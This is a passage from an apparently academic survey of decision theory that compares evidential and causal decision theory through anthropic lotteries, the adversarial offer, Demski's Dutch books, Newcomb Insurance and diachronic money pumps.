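Under SIA, her chance of winning depends on how many people would have her present evidence. If she follows the plan, there will be 1,001 of them if the ticket wins and one if it loses. Her probability of winning is therefore

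(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91

She expects the plan to bring the charity $91, compared with $10 if she donates her money directly, so she commits to it. By ordinary odds, the plan is worth 1 percent of $100, or $1, so her ex ante expected loss is $9 compared with keeping her money.

She doesn't need a thousand copies. With ten, her probability of winning is 0.11/1.10, or 10 percent, and the plan seems exactly as good as donating the $10. With eleven or more, she prefers the ticket.

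The seller doesn't need to know the agent's decision theory or offer any further trade. The ticket is part of the base problem, so the loss does not depend on a side-bet. Finnveden considers the case nearly decisive against combining SIA with EDT. Minimal-reference-class SSA avoids this version because someone has the agent's evidence whether the ticket wins or loses, so her probability of winning stays at 1 percent. But Finnveden now believes a similar scheme works against SSA with EDT, and he credits Vivek Hebbar with creating it by combining the lottery with a Dutch book.

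The case doesn't show which part of the combination is at fault. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends SIA against Briggs's Dutch book, and the same defence applies here.

### Managing the news

Clifton blames EDT for recommending the act that would be the best news, a problem he thinks the lottery makes especially clear. Making copies after a win can't help the ticket win, but planning to make them gives the agent evidence that it will.

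The complaint goes back to David Lewis, who charged in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think Lewis chose the wrong case to support it. He relied on Newcomb's problem, where other theories, including FDT, make the same recommendation as EDT.

A commenter replied to Clifton that there is nothing wrong with managing news about one's own decisions, and asked for cases in which doing so gives EDT bad results without updating on how many observers there are. If there are none, the fault lies in combining EDT with that updating. Clifton answered that EDT always chooses the best news. He accepted that SIA contributes to the strangeness of the lottery case, but thought SIA should be judged separately.

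His alternative is an updateful theory in which the agent considers, as in FDT, what would happen if its reasoning led to a different choice, and ignores other evidence that the choice provides. As he understands FDT, it would not recommend "buy and copy", but he allows that someone might construct a similar case against it.

The proposal doesn't help with the calculator bet. Copies who see "true" and run the same reasoning will choose alike, so an updateful FDT agent also multiplies a probability of 0.99 by 0.99N winning bets. A reader of *EDT with updating double counts* raised this point, and the reply was that the argument counts against updating in every non-causal decision theory. Clifton can accept this because he doesn't think the updateful agent's behaviour in the bet is an obvious mistake.

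### Whether 9,801 to 1 is correct

Other commenters defend the bet outright. One argues that seeing "true" supports two separate conclusions: X is probably true, and many copies are probably about to bet. The agent's decision really does affect how many copies bet, so she should include that number in her calculation.

A second commenter supports this with a cloning example. A single agent consults a calculator that is 99 percent reliable. Someone then makes N clones of her, with probability 0.99 if the calculator's answer is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. She sees "true", and it seems reasonable for her to accept odds of nearly 10,000 to 1 on behalf of all the clones. The commenter sees no important difference between this and the calculator bet.

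Finnveden replies that the two cases have different ex ante optimal policies. Suppose each bettor wins $1 if X is true and loses L dollars if it is false, and N is large enough to ignore the original agent. In the cloning story, a policy of accepting on "true" is worth

0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01N × L

dollars, which is positive for any L below 9,801. In the calculator bet it is worth

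0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × L

dollars, which is positive only for L below 99. The cloning story has two chance events, the calculator's answer and the cloning, and each favours X by 99 to 1. In the calculator bet, the reliability of the calculators determines how many copies see "true", and no further event adds support for X.

This answers the analogy, but a defender of updateful choice can still deny that ex ante value is the right standard. The dispute is partly about what to average over. One commenter imagines training many identical copies of a learning program and rewarding each according to the group's total winnings. Each round, the trainer randomly offers a bet either to the copies that saw "true" or to those that saw "false". A win rewards betting in about 99 percent of the copies, while a loss discourages it in only about 1 percent. With Christiano's stakes, the average reward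 for a copy that bets is +0.88N, so the copies learn to bet even though their average result per round is −4.5N.

Another response includes the copies who see "false". Suppose each of them can bet against X at the same stakes, and all N copies make the same choice. If they accept, 0.99N copies win $1 each and 0.01N lose $1,000 each, whether or not X is true, so the group loses $9.01N. An updateful EDT agent foresees this and refuses. The response works only if the copies who see "false" receive such offers and the agent regards her choice as evidence about theirs.

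### Unrelated bettors

A commenter in Finnveden's thread extends this idea to people who face different questions. An agent in a very big universe makes decisions the same way as many people who are betting on things she knows nothing about. If she accepts bad odds because of double counting, she should expect them to do so too. She hasn't seen their calculators, so she still judges their bets by the prior.

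Suppose there are M other groups, each with N copies and its own calculator question. At Christiano's stakes, accepting is worth +0.88N dollars for the agent's own group and −4.5N dollars for each other group. One unrelated group a fifth the size of hers is enough to make her refuse. The most she would risk to win $1 falls from $9,801 with no other groups to about $289 with one of equal size, $118 with ten and $101 with a hundred, and it approaches $99 as M grows.

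The same reasoning could lead an updateful EDT agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. If many distant agents face muggings of their own, paying is evidence that their counterparts would also pay, and about half of those agents could receive the prize.

Finnveden concedes that this may be right but finds it unsatisfying. EDT still favours double counting within the agent's own group, and the agent bets sensibly only because her decision is a small part of a large universe. If she faced a decision important enough to outweigh all the unrelated ones, she would accept the bad odds again. The commenter doubts that anyone could be confident of being in that position and adds that at such high stakes, utility might no longer be linear in money.

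## Causal decision theory and bets tied to one's own choice

CDT agents refuse the calculator bet because they ignore the evidence their choices provide about other people's choices, but ignoring that evidence exposes them to different losses. Newcomb's problem illustrates this poorly because a CDT agent still leaves with $1,000 and would never pay more than that to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a case in which a CDT agent could keep all her money by doing nothing, but gives some away.

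### The adversarial offer

A seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. Both know that his predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and she can't randomize in a way he can't predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *adversarial offer*.

Whichever box she buys contains $3 with probability 25 percent, so it is worth 75 cents and she loses 25 cents on average. An EDT agent sees this and buys nothing. A CDT agent reasons that her choice can't change what the seller did yesterday. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that he predicted she would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ her probability that he predicted she would buy neither. A box holds money unless he expected her to buy it, so

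P($3 in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P($3 in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀. At least one box therefore has a probability of one half or more of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to her, which is at least 50 cents above its price, so she buys a box. Once she has paid, she can infer from her purchase that the seller probably predicted it, and she values the box at 75 cents.

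A much weaker predictor could still profit. If the seller is right with probability ½ + ε, he can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55 percent accuracy, $2.10 would work. The buyer would value one of the boxes at 5 cents or more above its price and lose 5.5 cents on average.

The loss requires someone to offer the boxes, so a ban on trades would prevent it, as in Sleeping Beauty. But the loss requires no further trade, and the buyer knows all the rules, including how accurately the seller predicts her choice. If a critic objects that the seller knows more than the buyer, a third party can predict her choice and fill the boxes, so that the seller never learns what is inside.

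### Paying to avoid the offer

A quarter of purchases still win $2. A bookie might try to make the loss certain by letting the buyer return the box for a fee of 10 cents. After buying, she would accept, because a refund of 90 cents is better than a box worth 75 cents. But a CDT agent who foresees the refund expects to lose 10 cents by buying, so she buys nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead add an earlier trade. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays him 20 cents. She can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

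| Option | CDT's value on Monday | CDT's value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to cancel the sale | −$0.20 | no longer available |
| Buy the box that looks better | −$0.25 | at least +$0.50 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 |

On Monday, she treats her Tuesday choice as a fact to predict. She knows that she will buy a box and that it will probably be empty. So she pays the 20 cents, a certain loss, although she could have declined both offers for free.

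The opt-out reduces her expected loss by 5 cents, whereas an ex ante hedge would leave it unchanged. A seller who expects her to buy a box would therefore prefer that she decline the opt-out. She is paying for protection from her own later choice, and an EDT agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay for it too. The sure loss therefore adds little to the case against CDT beyond what the expected loss already shows.

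### The role of updating

In counterfactual mugging, an agent changes her mind when she learns how the coin landed, and in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent changes hers once the predictor has examined her. Between Monday and Tuesday, by contrast, the buyer learns nothing and the seller has already made his prediction, yet the value she assigns to a purchase rises by at least 75 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute this change to CDT treating an agent's present choice differently from her past and future ones.

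Giving up updating doesn't help her. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider *policy-CDT*, which follows the policy that CDT would have chosen at the start. On Monday, a policy of buying nothing is 20 cents better than opting out, so a policy-CDT agent never opts out. But the seller's prediction is already fixed by then, so a policy of buying one of the boxes looks at least 50 cents better than buying nothing. She therefore buys a box, with an expected loss of 25 cents, instead of opting out at a sure loss of 20 cents.

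An agent who follows policy-CDT would take only one box if she chose her policy before the prediction, but her behaviour then depends on when the problem starts. Suppose a predictor examines her on Friday and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If her first decision is on Saturday, she takes both boxes. If she also had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, policy-CDT may require her to take only one box on Saturday.

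An updateful EDT agent loses nothing in either version of the offer, so these cases give no reason to stop updating. They count against ranking acts by their causal effects.

### Demski's bets on the agent's own act

Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* adds bets to *Death in Damascus*, a problem in which Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him in the predicted city. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that a CDT agent who expects to stay in Damascus wants to go to Aleppo, as though Death could predict everything the agent does except this final decision.

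Suppose he settles on a probability of one half for each city. By his causal calculation, he has an even chance of survival wherever he goes. Demski adds two trades:

1. As he chooses, he can pay 1 unit of utility for a bet that pays 3 if he survives. He values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he accepts.
2. After he has acted, but before he finds out what happens, the bookie offers him 0.5 in exchange for 3 if he survives. He now gives himself no chance of survival, so he accepts again.

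The two payments of 3 cancel, and he loses 0.5 whatever happens. Foresight doesn't protect him, because the bookie makes the second offer whether or not he took the first bet. An EDT agent refuses the first bet, since he expects Death to find him in either city.

In 2020, Demski revised the argument to cover any act whose expected value differs between CDT and EDT, provided the agent gives that act a nonzero probability. Suppose a CDT agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time, and she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she will take only one box. Her probability that the opaque box is full is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3. The expected value of taking one box is therefore $300,000 under CDT and $750,000 under EDT.

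Before she chooses, a bookie offers her a $200 contract that applies only if she takes one box. It pays her $700,000 if the box is full and costs her $300,000 if it is empty. If she takes one box, the box is full with probability 75 percent, so the contract's expected value is $450,000. Because she has a 10 percent chance of taking one box, she values the contract at $45,000 and buys it.

As she chooses, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for $100. If she takes both boxes, the contract is void, so she is better off with the $100. If she considers taking one box, she uses her causal probability of 0.3 to value the contract at 0.3 × $700,000 − 0.7 × $300,000 = $0, so she again prefers the $100. She loses $100 whatever she does. An EDT agent who took one box would keep the contract.

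The bookie uses only the two valuations and the probability of the act, which the agent also knows. The agent observes nothing between the trades, so updating doesn't cause the loss here either. But a CDT agent who foresees that she will sell the contract back at a loss can decline to buy it, just as an agent can decline a commitment if she foresees the offer of release. Demski's earlier version doesn't have this weakness.

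Demski concludes that an act's causal and evidential values should agree whenever the agent might perform it. He treats this as a requirement on theories of causation, not as a reason to prefer EDT. To meet it, a theory would have to recognize the logical connection between an act and a prediction of it.

### Acts that never happen and bets that interfere

If the agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that she will take both boxes, she won't pay anything for the contract. If she thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that she would take only one box, it would be worth about 50 cents to her. A CDT agent who is certain of her choice is therefore safe from this bet. CDT and EDT assign the same value to taking both boxes, and differ only on the value of taking one box, which she never does.

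Demski gives several reasons why an agent might be unsure what she will do. She may try every option occasionally in order to learn, or she may still be deliberating. He also argues that CDT is supposed to advise everyone, including people who don't reliably follow it, and that its advice to them leads to a sure loss. In Death in Damascus, a CDT agent has more trouble staying certain, because expecting to go to one city gives her a reason to choose the other.

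Another difficulty is that a bet can change the decision it was supposed to test. A reader of *Dutch-Booking CDT* imagined an agent that can go left, for a payoff of 0, or right, for −10. It goes right only if a cosmic ray disrupts its reasoning, and being hit costs a further 1,000. CDT assigns going right a value of −10, but the agent's expected payoff conditional on going right is −1,010. To exploit the difference, a bookie might charge 1 unit for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. Going right would then earn a total of 1, so the agent would do it on purpose. Going right would no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray, and the difference between the two values would disappear.

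Demski proposes making the bets smaller than the gap between the options, which is 10 in this example. Suppose a ray strikes with probability one in a million. Before choosing, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a contract that returns 2 units if it goes right and a ray strikes. While choosing, it sells the contract back for a tenth of what it paid. It loses nine ten-millionths of a unit, too little to affect which way it goes. However, an EDT agent that goes left would also sell the contract, since the contract pays nothing if the agent goes left, so this example doesn't single out CDT.

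The Newcomb contract does separate the theories, and the bookie can scale it down too. At a thousandth of the original size, the agent values it at $45, buys it for 20 cents and sells it back for 10. Scaling doesn't work if two acts are exactly tied, because any bet that favours one of them can then determine which one the agent chooses. Demski concedes that the proposal isn't fully convincing, but he thinks people who accept Dutch books elsewhere have no good reason to forbid bets of this kind.

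### Rejecting the predictor or the probabilities

The simplest defence of CDT is that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough to exploit her. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. People are somewhat predictable even when they try not to be. By 2020, one rock-paper-scissors program had won 61 percent more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the source code of a buyer that is a deterministic computer program can predict it perfectly.

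Giving a CDT buyer a coin doesn't guarantee that she will toss it. She never strictly prefers tossing it to buying the box that looks better, so she may break ties in some predictable way. The seller can also discourage tossing by watching her and emptying both boxes if she takes out a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so she chooses a box herself.

One of Arif Ahmed's examples has no predictor. In *Betting on the Past*, Alice lives in a deterministic world and must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past has caused her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if this is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She can't change the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more either way, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes Bet 1, the proposition is false and she loses $1, whereas she would have won $1 with Bet 2. The loss depends on her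 having to bet. If she could decline and was already sure she would not take Bet 2, she would see that Bet 1 must lose and would refuse both.

Another defence denies that an agent can have probabilities for the options she is choosing between. Demski replies with an argument he has heard from philosophers. An imp on your shoulder that watches but never influences you could have probabilities for your acts, and they would have to obey the usual laws of probability. He sees no reason why your own probabilities should be different. A reader objected that the imp never has to choose, so it would never reach the point of selling the contract back.

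An agent who assigns no probabilities to her own acts can't put a price on Demski's contract. The adversarial offer still works against her, because p₀, p₁ and p₂ are probabilities about what the seller predicted. The opt-out also needs a probability for what she will do a day later, and it is harder to argue that she can't have one.

### Deliberating to a stable credence

Other replies accept these probabilities but require the agent to revise them as she deliberates. Ahmed's *Newcomb Insurance* shows the difficulty. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing but before opening anything, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

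| Plan | If predicted to take one box | If predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right 80 percent of the time, "right" is worth $5 and "wrong" is worth −$5, so she bets "right" whatever she has taken. But for each plan that includes "right", some other plan pays $50 more in both columns. Causalists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because doing so is certain to pay more, and Ahmed argues that CDT fails the same standard when it is applied to a sequence of choices. He grants that EDT fails it too, so he concludes only that causalists can't use the standard against their rivals.

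Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, examines what happens if the agent chooses a whole plan. If she leans towards one box, she thinks the predictor expected that, so taking both boxes and betting "wrong" looks best. Once she leans that way, taking one box and betting "wrong" looks better. Let q be her probability of taking one box. Her probability that the predictor expected this is

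p = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.6q + 0.2

Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" is worth 200p − 25 dollars, and taking one box and betting "wrong" is worth $75. These are equal when p is one half, which makes q one half as well.

Neal imagines her pressing a button to switch her tentative choice until a timer runs out at a moment she can't judge. Her final choice may then be effectively random, so a predictor that relies on statistics about people like her may not be right 80 percent of the time. He concludes that Newcomb Insurance can't arise without something fantastic, such as a machine that simulates her thoughts. He thinks ordinary Newcomb problems can arise without anything fantastic, because a decision to take both boxes doesn't undermine itself.

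The buyer in the adversarial offer has a similar problem, because leaning towards one box makes the other look better. If she settles on equal probabilities of buying each, each box seems worth at least $1.50, so she still prefers buying one to buying neither. On average, she gains 50 cents if the seller can't predict which box she buys, but loses 25 cents if he is still right 75 percent of the time.

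Some causalists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best to an agent who knows she will make it. No option in the adversarial offer is ratifiable. If she knew that she would decline, for example, she would expect both boxes to be full and want to buy one. Choosing by an unpredictable coin toss would be ratifiable unless the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever he foresees a toss.

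She can also refuse the boxes if she dislikes risk. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) argues that in similar cases by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, CDT recommends the risky option only to risk-neutral agents. A buyer who turns down an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1 would refuse the original offer. But a seller who is right 99.5 percent of the time could put $100 in each box he expects her not to buy. To avoid an average loss of 50 cents, she would then have to turn down what looks like an even chance of winning $99 or losing $1.

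Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a version of CDT for an agent who uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the least favourable one. For each box, one distribution gives a high probability that it is empty, so she buys neither. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that does better under every distribution.

### When an agent can carry out a plan

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks Newcomb Insurance does not count against CDT. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he argues, much as Hedden does, that an agent controls only her present act and should regard her later acts as she would another person's. An agent who takes one box and later bets "right" can therefore choose the best available act each time, even though a different pair of acts would have paid $50 more.

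In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz calls a plan *choosable* if it would be rational to select it when the options are whole plans, and *implementable* if the agent could rationally perform each of its acts when its time came. He gives a case where a plan can have one property without the other. He adds to Newcomb Insurance the option of letting a fair coin decide how many boxes to take. The predictor foresees everything except how the coin lands. The only choosable plan is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. But if the agent makes the two decisions separately, the version of CDT that Schwarz favours tells her to take one box and bet "right", and she gets $125. She does better when she can't choose both acts together, because the predictor then gives her better options.

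Schwarz also identifies conditions under which an agent can carry out a choosable plan. Her basic desires must stay the same, and she must receive no relevant information along the way. She must also know how her later self would respond to each thing she might do now. Given these conditions and one technical assumption, a plan that looks best to someone who expects to follow it continues to look best at every step. The result holds for a permissive form of CDT that allows any choice that looks best to someone who expects to make it. It doesn't apply to the buyer in the opt-out case, because none of her plans looks best once she expects to follow it.

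In the comments, Dmitri Gallow offers a harder case. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle. A predictor foresees which box she will end up with, leaves that box empty, puts $100 in the next one and puts a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Suppose she has taken A and gives probability x to the prediction that she will keep it. Keeping A has an expected value of 100x − 100 dollars and switching to B has one of 100x − 60, so CDT tells her to switch whatever x is. She then pays $60 and ends up with an empty box, whereas an agent who keeps her first box also ends up with an empty one but pays nothing.

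Schwarz replies that if the predictor can't foresee how the agent's indecision will resolve, all three predictions are equally likely and she should keep her box. If the predictor can foresee it, Schwarz agrees that she has to switch, and he finds the case worrying. The exchange of boxes is a side-trade that she could refuse at no cost. Like the opt-out, it gives her a sure loss even though she learns nothing about the world between her decisions.

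### Betting on the Red Sox

EDT agents also lose money steadily in some cases. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 percent of their games, and Mary bets on every game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win.

If Mary hears that she will win, EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, because she would gain $2 rather than the $1 she would gain on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, EDT still recommends the Red Sox, because she would lose $1 rather than the $2 she would lose on the Yankees. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents per game. CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, which gains her an average of 70 cents per game.

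Updating does matter in this case, as it does in Transparent Newcomb. Before the announcement, an EDT agent would commit to betting on the Yankees, and an updateless one would bet on them every time. The example involves no side-bet, but Mary has to place a bet. If she could pass whenever she heard that her bet would lose, she would bet only on the games the Red Sox win and gain 20 cents per game on average.

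Ahmed replies that a choice is foreseeably worse only if it is worse given what the agent knows at the time. Once Mary hears that she will win, she can foresee that betting on the Red Sox will pay her more. He compares her to someone who has felt faint all weekend and is considering a check-up. Most people who have a check-up on a Monday turn out to be ill that week, but this is no reason to skip it. The comparison is imperfect because the patient's faintness doesn't depend on whether they later see a doctor, whereas the announcement depends on how Mary will bet.

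In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz objects that Ahmed's standard already assumes EDT, because it judges choices by their expected payoff conditional on making them. He prefers to compare agents whose situations are alike in everything they can't control, which favours CDT, but admits he can't justify this without assuming his own view.

Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, also argue that the example is subtly incoherent. Some ways of betting do make the predictor's task impossible. Suppose Mary bets on the Yankees when she hears that she will win and on the Red Sox when she hears that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would be false.

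## What remains when trades are foreseen, refused or forbidden

Looking ahead protects an agent who buys a commitment to pay Omega, but it leads the buyer in the adversarial offer to pay for an opt-out. In 1992, Patrick Maher based a general objection to diachronic Dutch books on foresight. He argued that an agent who knows what the bookie will offer later will foresee the Dutch book and refuse the first trade.

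### Backward induction

An agent with foresight can plan by *backward induction*. She works out what she would choose at the last offer, treats that choice as settled, and moves back one offer at a time until she reaches the present. Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, applies the method to an agent with cyclic preferences, who prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. She owns x, and a trader offers her y for x, then z for y, then x for z, charging a small fee each time. If she accepts every trade, she gets x back and is three fees poorer.

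Suppose the trader leaves for good once she refuses. At the third offer, she would swap z for x. So if she accepted the second offer, she would end up with x after paying three fees, whereas if she refused it, she would keep y after paying one. She prefers y to x, so she would refuse. Knowing this, she accepts the first offer, pays one fee and keeps y, which she prefers to x even after the fee.

The result changes if the trader visits three times whatever she does, and repeats any offer she has refused. On the last visit she will accept whatever trade is open. So if she holds y on the second visit, she will end up with z if she refuses and with x, which she prefers, if she accepts. Similar reasoning favours accepting at every other point. She therefore makes all three trades, even though she knows they will return her to x with less money.

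A weakness of backward induction is its assumption that the agent would still trust her later self at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a pump in which backward induction always recommends a move that ends the sequence. The problem also matters little when there are only two stages, because an agent making her first choice has made no earlier mistakes.

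### A bettor who comes back

Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, had already used a persistent bettor to answer Maher. The agent in Lewis's book gives H a probability of 0.6 given E but plans to move to 0.8 if she learns E. Maher would have her refuse both to sell the ticket on H and to take the bet on E. But if E turns out to be true, the bettor can still offer her a ticket on H for 80 cents, and she will buy it because the price is fair by her new probability.

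That purchase is worth −10 cents by her prior, so refusing the early trades leaves her with an expected loss of 10 cents, the same amount she would lose for certain by accepting everything. As Skyrms writes of her position, "Deciding now not to bet ever is not an option." If the bettor pays her an extra cent per trade, refusing the early trades is worth −9.5 cents and accepting them is worth −7.5 cents, so she accepts.

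The bettor also has a reason to return. If he shares her prior and conditionalizes, he values the ticket at 60 cents and sells it for 80. He expects to gain 20 cents whether or not she made the earlier trades, so his plan to return is credible.

Isaac Levi argues in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002) that such arguments do not show that the agent is irrational. When she makes her first choice, she can accept or refuse the trades in front of her, but she can only predict her later choices. Refusing every trade would leave her better off, but she never has that option. Levi compares her loss to a tax on having certain beliefs or preferences, and denies that being open to taxation is irrational. Hedden, who defends a time-slice view, excuses her for a similar reason.

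Rabinowicz responds by changing the example so that the agent could settle the whole series of choices at the outset, but considers each offer separately as it arrives. She can then refuse everything, as can someone who faces several bets at once. In both cases the agent loses because she decides piecemeal, since anyone who looked at the whole package would reject it. He concludes that people who want to decide piecemeal without being exploited have a practical reason to avoid beliefs that make them exploitable. The reason is stronger for bets spread over time, because they are harder to settle together. It is still only a practical reason, and he doesn't think a betting argument alone can show that a rule of belief is rationally required.

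This diagnosis fits the dispute over updating well, because an updateless agent settles all her choices together, while an updateful agent makes them one at a time. Conditionalizing makes it safe to choose one at a time in ordinary problems, but not in problems with predictors or copies.

Skyrms agrees with Maher that an agent should weigh the drawbacks of avoiding a Dutch book against the benefits. He also agrees with Levi that the Dutch book argument doesn't show that everyone needs a rule for updating.

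### Three agents who look ahead

Whether foresight helps depends on what happens after the agent turns down the first trade.

| Agent | If she turns down the first trade | What she does with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of a commitment to pay Omega | There is no release to buy | Declines the commitment and loses nothing |
| Evidential thirder in Briggs's book | The awakening bets still come | Takes the Sunday bet and loses for certain |
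| CDT agent offered an opt-out | The boxes go on sale | Pays for the opt-out and loses for certain |

The seller of the commitment gains nothing by persisting. He can't release the agent from a contract she never signed, and if he offers it again before the toss, she will decline for the same reason as before.

Beauty is in the position of Skyrms's agent. She will be offered the awakening bets whatever she does on Sunday, and the Sunday bet improves her expectation in any case, so she takes it. As Rabinowicz points out about a similar book, the agent only has to believe that her present choice will affect neither the later offer nor her response to it, so she doesn't need backward induction. If the bookie offered the awakening bets only to people who had taken the Sunday bet, Beauty would refuse it and keep her money.

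The bookie has good reason to return when she wakes, because the awakening bets earn him nearly $5 on average, calculated with the prior probabilities. He has less reason to offer the Sunday bet, because it costs him the bonus and only makes his profit certain.

For the CDT agent, foresight causes the sure loss, because she pays to opt out only if she predicts that she will buy a box. If she wrongly expected to buy nothing, she would keep the 20 cents on Monday, then buy a box and lose slightly more on average. Even with foresight, she can't get the outcome she would like best, which is to pay nothing and buy nothing.

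### Turning down a favourable bet

An agent might escape a Dutch book by refusing to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only some versions of the Dutch book argument assume that an agent will accept every bet her beliefs make acceptable. Rescorla makes this assumption in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* because the policy is compatible with expected utility theory, but so is refusing bets that are exactly fair. The bookie's small bonus makes the bet favourable, so refusing it is no longer compatible with the theory.

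An updateful agent who refuses a favourable bet gives up expected value by her own calculation. With a 30-cent bonus, Beauty values Briggs's awakening bet at 50 cents. She may have an ordinary reason to refuse, such as a dislike of gambling, but then the bet was never worth 50 cents to her and the bookie would have to offer more. If she refuses because the bet combines badly with Sunday's, she is acting on Sunday's probabilities instead of her present ones. She then avoids the loss by choosing as an updateless agent would, so her refusal doesn't defend updateful choice.

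She could instead adopt a general rule against betting. The rule would bind her when she wakes only if it worked as a commitment, and she would also miss any good bets. At the lamp, an agent who never bets gives up an expected $3. Refusing also doesn't help when the refusal itself causes the loss, as in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Banning hedges and banning all offers

If a rule forbids the bookie from offering ex ante hedges, the agent's expected total barely changes. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, notes that diachronic Dutch books use a side-bet of this kind to make the loss certain. The bet on E does this in Lewis's Dutch book, and the Sunday bet does it in Briggs's. The ban therefore answers a critic who objects only to the certainty of these losses, but not one who objects to their expected size.

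Some sure losses survive a ban on hedges. The resold commitment and the opt-out aren't hedges, because each changes the agent's expected total.

A ban on all offers removes every loss in Sleeping Beauty, Conitzer's coloured rooms and the adversarial offer, but it doesn't help the agent who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging or the traveller in the desert.

In real life, as under a partial ban, few of these bets are available. If Beauty thought there was one chance in a thousand that a bookie would be waiting when she woke, her willingness to accept his bets would cost her about half a cent on average. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, reports the common complaint that no clever bookie knows our degrees of belief and can force us to bet. A Dutch book therefore gives most people little reason to worry about losing money.

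### Bets that change what they measure

A betting argument also assumes that offering a bet leaves the agent's beliefs and values unchanged. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) gives several cases in which it doesn't. You may be confident of falling asleep tonight, but if you bet on it, you might lie awake trying to win. An offer can also be evidence, since a stranger who wants to bet against you may know something you don't. Frank Ramsey noticed the problem in 1926 and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which alters the field.

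In a case from Bradley and Leitgeb, the offer doesn't change your belief but still affects your choice. You will be offered a bet on a fair coin whether it lands heads or tails, but if it lands heads, someone will secretly replace all the money with forgeries. Your probability of heads is still one half, but you should refuse an even-odds bet on heads because any money you won would be fake.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson give a rough condition for a CDT agent. A bet on a claim A that costs C and pays S is acceptable to her if

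C/S ≤ P(A would be true if she made the bet | she has the chance to make it)

The right-hand side equals her ordinary probability of A only if neither the chance to bet nor the bet itself makes a difference. An EDT agent must also consider what her acceptance reveals. In their example, you are confident that you aren't a gambler, and someone offers you a bet on it, but taking the bet would be evidence that you are one. EDT counts this evidence against accepting, while CDT ignores it.

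They mention Sleeping Beauty as a similar case, because accepting a bet gives Beauty evidence that she would also accept it at another awakening. This greatly changes the odds at which an evidential agent will bet. Suppose someone offers her, at each awakening, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. An evidential halfer pays at most 33 cents for it, and an evidential thirder at most 20 cents, because both expect to buy two losing tickets if the coin landed tails. A bookie who inferred their beliefs from these prices would mistake the halfer for a thirder.

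Armendt discusses the objection that Dutch books also presuppose *value-independence*, meaning that the value of one bet doesn't depend on which others the agent holds. The person who would pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for a ticket on dry weather might buy the first, notice that adding the second would guarantee her a dollar, and offer only 40 cents for it. Her beliefs would still break the laws of probability, but the bookie could no longer collect 20 cents.

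The objection doesn't protect Beauty. Even if an evidential thirder who wakes holding the Sunday bet values the two bets as a package, she still values the package at 50 cents more than the Sunday bet alone. She accepts the second bet because her valuation of the package has changed since Sunday.

### Bookies who misread beliefs

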